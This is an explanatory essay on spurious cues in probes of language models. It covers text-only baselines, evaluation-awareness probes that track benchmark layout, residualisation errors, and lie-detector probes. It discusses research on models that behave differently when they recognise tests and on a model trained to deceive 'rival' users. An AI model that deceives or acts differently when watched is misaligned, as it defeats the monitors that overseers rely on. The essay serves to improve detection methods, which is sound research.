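*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a reason and a claim, and the model must pick which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. BERT scored 77% in the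 best of 20 runs, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the items require world knowledge that the dataset doesn't supply.

They measured how useful each word was as a cue. A word's coverage is the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two warrants, and its productivity is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. The word "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A rule that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word doesn't help, would therefore be right on

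0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%

of the items. In the test set the productivity of "not" was only 52%, so the same rule would score just under 52% there. Any success that BERT had through word cues must have come from combining many of them.

BERT's best run still scored 71% when it saw only the warrants. Niven and Kao attribute the other six points to cues in the reasons and claims, because adding the reason raised the best score by about four points and adding the claim by two. This arithmetic is rather loose, since gains from separate experiments need not add up, and all these figures are the best of 20 runs on the test set. The medians were 71% for the full input and 67.5% for the warrants alone.

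Their other experiment is more convincing. For each item they added a copy with the claim negated, which switches the right answer. Each warrant is then right once and wrong once, so the words in the warrants alone can't predict the answer. BERT, trained only on data without the negated claims, averaged 50% on this balanced test set and reached only 53% in its best run. At least on this dataset, its original score reflected little or no understanding of arguments.

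### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Large language models usually answer benchmark questions without being fine-tuned on the benchmark, so researchers delete part of the prompt instead of training a new classifier. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), the models had to choose among lettered answer options without seeing the question. They beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks, by up to 33 points. The paper found no evidence that memorised test items alone explained this.

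Models may succeed on prompts that show only the answer options because the question writers made the right answer longer or more carefully qualified than the others. A model can also infer the likely question from the options. Given "Paris", "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Nice", it could guess that the question asks for the capital of France. *Artifacts or Abduction* reports that models had some ability to infer the question this way, which is a real skill but not the one the benchmark's designers set out to measure.

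In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that offers one true and one false option for each question.

The position of the right answer can be a cue too. If the right answer is A in 40% of the items, a model that always answers A will score 40%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The majority-class baseline reveals this cue, and shuffling the options removes it.

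### Identifiers, row order and source

Labels can also leak through fields that seem irrelevant to the task. In the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, entrants had to detect breast cancer from X-ray images. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich later described in a paper on leakage how the patient ID, which should have been arbitrary, predicted who had cancer. This was probably because the organisers had combined records from several sources, each with its own range of IDs and its own cancer rate. Using the ID could raise an entrant's score but would not help detect cancer in new patients.

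The file names in the invented study inflate the probe's score only if they reach the model, but row order can leak the label even if the model never sees the row numbers. Suppose the team numbers its rows from 0 and lists the five deceptive prompts before the five honest ones in every family. The last digit of the row number then gives the label. If the team also records activations in batches of five, every batch will contain only one class. Software usually pads the shorter prompts in a batch to the length of the longest, which can slightly change the recorded activations. In principle, a probe could use those differences between batches to predict the label without detecting deception.

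A classifier given only the metadata (ID, row number, source, length and answer position) is a quick test for all of this, but it has to be flexible enough to fit the pattern. In the example, ranking the prompts by the last digit gives an AUROC of 1, but ranking them by row number gives only 0.51, because the order separates the classes only within a family and just one in 40 possible pairs comes from the same family.

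In studies of harmful requests, a prompt's source can often reveal whether it is labelled harmful. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) followed the usual practice of taking harmful requests from one set of datasets and harmless ones from another, so a classifier given only the dataset's name would have been right every time. The model isn't given that name, but its input includes each dataset's typical phrasing, which may be nearly as informative.

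### Word counts against activation probes

The usual check for a probe on activations is a text-only baseline, which uses all the words of the prompt but none of the language model's processing. A common version counts words, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits a linear classifier to the result. It ignores word order, except within any short phrases it also counts.

Wang and colleagues compared probes that flag harmful requests with a similar baseline, a classifier based on words and short phrases. On new examples from the same datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate, and the classifier scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The labels in these datasets could therefore be predicted nearly as accurately from the wording as from the activations.

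Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found the same problem in many more datasets. They wanted to predict how a probe's error falls as the model and the number of labelled examples grow, but many public datasets were too easy to show a trend. They tested 26 datasets and could score a text-only baseline with grouped splits on 14 of them, where its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 labelled examples, a probe reached 0.90 or more on half of those 14.

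Wu and Wei conclude that a bag of words separates the labels in all of these datasets. This is fair for the datasets where the baseline scores highest, but too strong for those where it scores lowest. A baseline with an AUROC of 0.70 could not account for a probe that scored 0.95 on the same data. The result also does not cover the 12 datasets without a usable baseline score.

To fix this, they built six new datasets from contrastive pairs. In one pair from the truth dataset, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps. Every false ending is true of someone else, so a classifier can learn little about the label from the ending alone. Some cues remained, though. For two kinds of fact in the test set, a classifier that saw one statement at a time used spelling to reach AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.61. One kind was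 a person's given name, where the correct name often resembles the full name in the same sentence.

Pairs of harmful and harmless requests were harder to balance. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, for example by changing "twenty pound notes" to "stage money notes". As it wrote, a program tracked words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Further editing cut the difference to 7,377 out of about 523,000 pairs, or 1.4%. That is small for one word, but a classifier can add up the evidence from hundreds of words.

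When both classes contain the same alarming words, probes can do much better than word counts. The XSTest dataset contrasts questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" with questions like "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes on four models with four text-only baselines on this dataset. Prompt length had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance. Single words scored 0.679 and short sequences of characters 0.728, while the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931. Reporting the best of the four baselines favours the baseline, so if anything it understates the probes' advantage.

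Tsatsos then tested the same classifiers, without refitting them, on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The best text-only baseline scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, so the probes' advantage nearly disappeared for one model. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they evidently responded in part to how harmful a request sounded.

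Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, went further and wrote test items whose wording points to the wrong answer. Their probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes anything in the world. In one item, the user's request includes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The text-only baselines used words, characters or sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a sentence from a separate model).

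| Test data | Measure | Text-only baselines | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary ones from different datasets | Accuracy | 84–100% | over 98% |
| XSTest | AUROC | 0.73 (best of four) | 0.88–0.93 |
| OR-Bench | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Tool-use requests, main test | All three labels right | 83–86% | 92–95% |
| Tool-use requests, misleading wording | All three labels right | 36–39% | 58–62% |

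On the main test, the baselines came within about 10 points of the probes. On the misleading items, the gap doubled to at least 20 points, which is far too large to be chance with 220 items. The probes therefore used information that these baselines could not. But the probes also scored 30 to 34 points lower than on the main test, either because the misleading words affected them or because the items were harder in other ways. Choo and colleagues describe the set as a targeted stress test and acknowledge that they have not ruled out stylistic shortcuts in their data.

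### Interpreting a high or a low baseline

A high baseline shows that a cue is enough to predict the label, but not that the model or probe uses it. Suppose that in the invented study the words alone give an AUROC of 0.90 and the probe scores 0.95. The probe may also rely on the words and use them slightly better, or it may track deception and ignore the words. These two explanations are easiest to tell apart on prompts where the wording and the label disagree. If "secretly" and similar words predict the label 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, a test set of 80 will contain about eight such prompts. If the probe gets five of the eight right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such prompts runs from 24% to 91%, so the team would need to write many more of them.

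Wang and colleagues created such prompts by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Unlike the high baseline alone, these results are direct evidence that the probes relied on phrasing.

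Models don't always rely on the cues available to them. In *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger edited the premises in a set of 600 inference items to test whether a model would depart from the answer that the hypothesis alone suggests. They found that a model could learn to use the premise even though its training data was full of hypothesis-only cues.

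Subtracting the baseline from the full score doesn't measure reliance either. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote inference items in three rounds to fool existing models. On the last two rounds, a model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis scored 43.3% and 43.0%, while a hypothesis-only version scored 42.6% and 41.5%. The paper concludes that the gaps were small because the items were too hard for the full model. With the same training data, the full model scored about 86% on MultiNLI and the hypothesis-only version just over 50%, which suggests that the full model had learned to use the premise.

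A low baseline score is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be too weak to find the cue. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset that Niven and Kao later balanced, found that its models did no better than guessing in one configuration, and took this as a sign that words and phrases alone could not solve the task. Niven and Kao's simplest classifier, which ignores word order, averaged only 57% on the warrants and missed most of what BERT could extract from the same sentences.

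Too little data can have the same effect. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared several ways of collecting inference items and found lower hypothesis-only scores for its new methods. The paper warns that the lower scores might only reflect lower-quality data, and that its training sets were small.

Some cues lie in the combination of two parts of the input, so no partial-input baseline can find them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with artificial datasets. Suppose each premise and each hypothesis ends in a random 0 or 1, and the label is "entailment" exactly when the two digits match. Neither digit alone predicts the label, so a classifier that sees only one sentence scores 50%, while one that sees both can score 100% by comparing the digits, without understanding either sentence. The paper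 also reports a milder case in SNLI, where adding trivial patterns from the premise let a hypothesis-only model solve 15% of the "hard" items.

A team should therefore try several baselines of increasing strength before it concludes that the label can't be predicted from the words. For a probe that reads prompts, there is no obvious point at which to stop, because the model computes its activations from the text and a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. If word counts match the probe, the claim that it detects deception is doubtful, but if only another large language model can match it, the label may well depend on what the text means.

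## Experiments that vary format and label separately

Prompts where a cue and the label disagree can show whether a probe relies on the cue, but some datasets contain none. For example, if every deceptive prompt is an email and every honest one is a chat message, a probe that detects deception and a probe that detects emails will agree on every example. A crossed design adds honest emails and deceptive chat messages, so each label appears in each format.

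More data of the original kind would not help. Let c be +1 for deception and −1 for honesty, let f be +1 for an email and −1 for a chat message, and suppose the probe's score is

a·c + b·f

In the original dataset c and f are always equal, so the score is (a + b)·c. A pure deception probe (a = 1, b = 0) and a pure email probe (a = 0, b = 1) give identical scores, however many examples there are. On an honest email the score is b − a, and on a deceptive chat message it is a − b. The probe therefore classifies both new combinations correctly if a is larger than b, and misclassifies both if b is larger.

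Testing an ordinary probe on the new combinations shows what it relies on. If researchers also fit the probe on equal numbers of all four combinations, format no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to use something else.

### Evaluation prompts and benchmark format

A model that can recognise a test might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers have looked for this ability, called evaluation awareness, by training probes to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use). But the evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks with rigid layouts, and the deployment prompts from chat logs.

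In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and label separately in experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the usual probe on only benchmark questions and chat messages, with 1,076 of each, and a second probe on all four combinations of format and label. The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the chat messages, so the two sets were matched on length.

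| Prompts | Source | Usual probe: labelled "evaluation" | Four-cell probe: labelled "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (benchmarks) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | Opening lines from MuTual (a dialogue test) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | First user messages from ShareGPT (chat logs) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten by the model DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

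The usual probe classified nearly all the reformatted chat messages as "evaluation" and none of the casual evaluation prompts. These results are for layer 24, but the other layers in the paper gave almost the same ones. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone without changing the layout, the probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation", so formal language was not the cause.

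The 94.5% figure was much lower at first. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an "Answer:" field in some of the rewritten prompts, and with those fields in place the usual probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation". Removing the fields raised the figure to 94–95%. The filled-in answers probably made the rewrites look less like benchmark questions, since real benchmark prompts leave the answer out. The leaked field hid part of the probe's failure on a control rather than inflating a score, and without the clean-up Devbunova might have concluded that the probe was partly sensitive to context.

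The labels in the two added cells are debatable. Once DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a user's question as a multiple-choice item, any reader would take it for a test question, and the label "deployment" reflects only where the content came from. Similarly, nothing marks the opening line of a dialogue as a test once the task that followed it is removed. Devbunova calls these prompts an approximation. The experiment shows convincingly that the usual probe responds to layout, but it is less clear that the probe misclassified the prompts in these two cells.

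Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, put the same four kinds of prompt to 32 models and had the models themselves classify them. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts, and called most prompts in benchmark format "evaluation" whatever their origin. A classifier that goes only by format has an AUROC of

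0.5 + (p − q)/2

where p is the share of evaluation prompts in benchmark format and q is the share of deployment prompts in that format. When the two shares are equal, as in a balanced crossed design, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### Context or source in the four-cell probe

No source in the table supplies both labels, so the four-cell probe could reach the same scores by learning to associate MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual with "evaluation", and ShareGPT and DeepSeek-V3's rewriting with "deployment". Devbunova nevertheless concludes that the probe learned the context, and Nayan and colleagues also describe its success as a genuine context signal. The test could not distinguish these explanations, because Devbunova split the pooled prompts at random, 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, so both parts contained every source. A chat message could also be in the fitting data while its rewritten version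 was in the test data.

A linear probe could easily pick up a prompt's source. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so if the prompts from each cell form a tight cluster, a linear probe can usually separate the four clusters under any assignment of two labels. It can always do so if the clusters are tight enough and their centres don't all lie in one plane. Models of other kinds of data also preserve traces of source. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) fitted probes to predict which of two datasets a brain recording came from. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models tested, and about 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the dataset labels. The paper points out that equipment, processing and patients all differ between the two datasets, so the result doesn't show which of these differences the probes detected.

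Another result in Devbunova's paper supports the source explanation. Devbunova ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test models' safety. These evaluation prompts mostly lack a benchmark layout and come from sources that the probes had not seen. The four-cell probe labelled none of the 920 prompts "evaluation", although it had labelled all the MuTual lines that way. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors, and it is also the closest the paper comes to a test on new sources. The test is imperfect because a real user could also send a harmful request, but a user could just as easily send the first line of a MuTual dialogue.

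A simple control would show how well a probe can separate groups of texts by source alone. *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, a neuroscience study, used brain scans to predict whether people expected to see a face or a house. Four geometric shapes had signalled a face and four others a house, so the classifier might have been detecting the shapes. The researchers regrouped the eight shapes so that each group had equal numbers of face and house signals, and checked whether a classifier could still separate the groups. The equivalent for Devbunova's data would be to group benchmark questions with chat messages, and MuTual lines with rewritten messages, so that each group contains one cell of each context and one of each format. If a probe separated these groups almost perfectly, traces specific to each cell would be enough to explain the four-cell result.

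An even better design varies the label within each cell. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to hide one of five concepts, using two fine-tuning protocols, two settings of another parameter and four ways of recording activations, for 16 cells in total. All five concepts appear in every cell, so the researchers can fit a probe in one cell and test it in the other 15. A feature that is constant within a cell cannot predict the concept there. Devbunova's cells each contain only one label, so this test is impossible with them.

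*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fits its probe on 16 pairs of prompts rather than on whole datasets. The prompts in each pair share a task, but one frames it as a request for help and the other as a test. Each task appears under both labels, so its content can't predict the label. However, the test framing can include explicit references to a benchmark, so the probe may learn to detect such words. The paper also still tests the probe on whole datasets (chat logs and three benchmarks).

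### Regressing out the source

When researchers can't build the missing combinations, they sometimes try to remove the confound from the activations by residualising. They predict each activation from the confound by linear regression, subtract the prediction, and fit a probe to the residuals.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the model Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0 (formal logic), 250 inductive problems from ARC-Challenge (school science) and 250 abductive problems from αNLI, where the task is to pick the best explanation for two observations. At layer 32 of 40, a probe identified the reasoning mode with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and a probe for the source dataset also scored 100%. After the researchers regressed out the source,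 the number of answer options and the response length, both probes fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Sahoo and colleagues concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because every LogiQA problem was labelled deductive, every ARC problem inductive and every αNLI problem abductive. Regressing out the source therefore also regressed out the reasoning mode.

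To see what this does, take a single activation h, a label y and a source s, with y and s scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Suppose

h = a·y + b·s + noise

where a is the strength of the real signal. Regressing h on s alone gives a slope of b + a·r, because the source also gets the credit for the part of the label that it predicts. Subtracting the prediction leaves

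residual = a·(y − r·s) + noise

Removing format leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the label's variance, where r is the correlation between format and label. If 90% of deceptive prompts and 10% of honest ones are emails, r is 0.8 and only 36% of the variance remains. If r is 1, format and label are identical, so removing format leaves only noise, however strongly the model represents the label. Sahoo and colleagues would have found chance accuracy even if the model represented reasoning mode perfectly.

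With three classes, regressing out the source gives every class the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that no linear predictor can then have a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations, provided the loss is convex, as it is for the usual linear probes. With a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. That average score is now the same for every class, so always predicting it does at least as well. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates, but with 250 examples per source and a modest penalty it would still remove nearly all of the difference between the class averages.

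*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even then, nonlinear classifiers may recover the removed attribute, and that equal class averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if one class's four examples score 0, 0, 0 and 4 and the other class's four all score 1, both classes average 1, but the second scores higher in three-quarters of the pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

So the drop from 100% to chance shows that this dataset can't be used to test whether the model has separate representations of reasoning modes. It doesn't show that the model lacks them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length. But that test would also be hard to interpret. The probe was still nearly perfect when they kept only the two datasets with four options, so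 accuracy would probably stay high, and differences in vocabulary or subject could explain it as easily as differences in reasoning.

The option-count check seems to contain an error. The paper reports that a classifier given only the number of options gets 33.3% of the problems right, but it should get about two-thirds right, because it can identify all the αNLI problems, which have two options, and guess correctly on half of the rest.

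Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes. The closest description matched the intended mode in 42.5% of cases, which they took as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way in all three. But with several hundred answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the answers did differ somewhat between modes. That difference may come from the subject matter, or the comparison may be too crude to detect a larger one. Their steering experiment used at most 15 problems, too few to settle whether the model's reasoning changes between modes.

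In counterbalancing, researchers drop or repeat examples until every source has the same mix of labels. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares counterbalancing with regression as ways to correct for two confounds, the sex of the teenagers and the site that recruited them. It also checks each correction by testing whether the brain scans still predict the confound and whether the confound still predicts the label. Counterbalancing needs at least some examples of each label from each source. Sahoo and colleagues' data lack these, so counterbalancing would have failed and made the problem obvious, whereas regression returned a number that looked like a finding. For future work, they suggest comparing types of reasoning within LogiQA and building a benchmark where all three modes share one format.

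### True answers and prescribed answers

Two labels can also coincide when all the data come from one template. Many proposed lie detectors are probes trained to predict the true answer from a model's activations while the model answers honestly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the labels used to fit such a probe can, on their own, make it score below chance when the model deceives. A below-chance score is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

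In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Each trial uses a new pair of letters to stand for 0 and 1, so a probe can't simply learn which letter the model is about to write. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted on these trials to predict the true bit is therefore identical to one fitted to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

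On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for the truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½·P(s₁ = s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative examples swap places, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½·P(s₁ = s₀)

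One of the two scores must be higher unless they are tied, so the two AUROCs sum to 1. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu checked the sum at 751 combinations of model configuration and layer and found it correct to within rounding error. As the paper says, the check tests only the code, since the result follows from the labels.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that Jayabahu trained by reinforcement learning to play the game. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label throughout, scored 1.000 in all three runs. The true bit was therefore still present in the activations, although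 the ally-only probe seemed to show the opposite. In four other configurations, covering three model families in all, the ally-only probe scored between 0.000 and 0.056 and the mixed probe again scored 1.000.

The comparison slightly favors the mixed probe, which was fitted on 700 examples, while the ally-only probe had about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers. More ally trials could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the two labels agree on every one of them, but they might have changed which mixture of features the probe learned. Fitting the mixed probe on 175 ally and 175 rival trials would have removed this doubt. The result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

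The labels also don't determine which interpretation a probe will follow. Two other models gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was, so they were right about half the time by chance. Their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth on rival trials. Testing on more ally trials can't reveal which interpretation a probe follows. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes fitted under different system prompts were both 100% accurate on new ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

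The mixed probe may only be reading a copy of the bit, because the prompt states it. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that required the model to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with an inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. However, the model in this version deceived rivals less reliably, and attempts to train one that always deceived them about an inferred bit failed.

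Jayabahu cites a similar case from 2024, in which Bürger and colleagues found that a "truth direction" learned only from affirmative statements partly reflected whether a statement was affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements separated truth from negation.

### When nobody can label the missing examples

Jayabahu could separate the labels because the game's rules set the true bit on every trial. The remedy needs labelled examples of deception, and Jayabahu acknowledges that a monitor's operators may have none from a model they have not yet caught deceiving.

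The usual substitute is to instruct a model to be honest in half the prompts and to deceive in the other half, then fit a probe to the instruction. On trials where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie, Jayabahu calculates how often "the prompt asked for a lie" agrees with "the model lied":

agreement = ½·[(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

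The instruction label and the lie label agreed in 78% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, which lied in 11.8% and 68.8% of cases under one pair of instructions. They agreed in every case for Gemma-2-9B, which always obeyed, so no amount of data could show whether a probe detected the instruction or the lie. Separating the two takes more trials when the model is more obedient. Collecting 25 trials where the labels disagree takes about 500 trials if they agree 95% of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time.

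Smith and colleagues argue that the shortage is more serious because researchers often can't tell whether an example should be labelled strategic deception. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly change a model's prompt so that deception would no longer serve a purpose, then check whether it stops. By this standard, the lies in Jayabahu's game can be reliably labelled "false answer" but not "strategic deception", because reinforcement learning may have taught the model only to report the opposite bit whenever the word "rival" appears.

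These tests are a kind of crossed design, and they work only if the new prompt changes one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to move from that claim, even when told to stop role-playing. They suggest that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false statements were honest. With prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the same request almost always made it drop the assigned character.

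A model's written reasoning offers clearer labels, because a model that writes down a plan to mislead someone leaves little room for doubt. But if all the deceptive examples come from such transcripts, deception and talk of deception coincide, just as truth and prescribed answer do on ally trials. A probe may then learn to detect only the talk. The missing examples are cases where a model deceives without writing down its plan, and labelling those is the job for which researchers wanted the detector. Smith and colleagues consider four other workarounds:

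- detecting any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive
- fine-tuning a model to hold a known belief and lie about it
- studying deception that arises without prompting in more realistic tasks
- hoping that detectors fitted on simple cases will generalise

The first two still require researchers to establish what the model believes, and unprompted deception often has several plausible explanations. Smith and colleagues argue that without examples researchers can label with confidence, nobody can test whether a detector fitted on simple cases works on strategic deception. They do not predict that such detectors will fail.

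## Scores of meaningless probes and of reworded prompts

A probe with no information about a property rarely behaves like a random guesser, which would get an AUROC of 0.5. It may have memorised which words go with which label, or respond to some large difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their layout. Papers on probes often treat any score well above 0.5 as evidence, but a meaningless probe may reach such a score too. Researchers can measure what a meaningless probe scores by building one and testing it the same way.

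### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for grammar. They fitted probes to activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word should have. Then they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and fitted the same kind of probe to the random tags. If "dog" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help with random tags, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

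selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, and the difference, its selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This second probe is flexible enough to have memorised most of its answers, even though it does about as well as the linear probe on the real tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

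Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe used it as a shortcut.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the paper argues that the best classifier for that task only memorises each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Activations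 contain information about which word they came from, so the control score depends on them as well as on the probe.

A control works better when researchers design it around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they must detect something besides position.

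### Untrained networks and partly random autoencoders

Hewitt and Liang also fitted probes to an untrained network that took ELMo's word embeddings as its input. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.3%, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. A network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives, and for most words that is enough to guess the tag. But the probe's selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer, so the similar accuracies didn't mean that ELMo had learned nothing about grammar.

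Random networks have since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, stands for one recognisable concept. To test this, they show a language model the texts that most activate a latent and ask it to write an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to distinguish words that activate the latent from words that don't, and the researchers score its performance by AUROC.

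In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. In the larger models, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The score fell to near chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

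Latents in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, which made them easy to explain. Latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

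*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which part of the autoencoder is random and the language model is unchanged. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. When a probe could use only a few latents, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. When researchers used the latents to edit the model's knowledge, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72.

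One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Such a direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. A near-tie with this baseline is therefore weaker evidence than a near-tie with directions that can't move at all. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a more direct test on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In its more realistic version, three of the four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

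### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Researchers build many probes for evaluation awareness from two sets of prompts, one that tells the model it is in a test and one that describes ordinary use. They take the difference between the average activations for the two sets, as they would for a steering vector, and use it to score a separate set of labelled prompts. The method has no rule for wording the two descriptions, so researchers have to choose the wording themselves.

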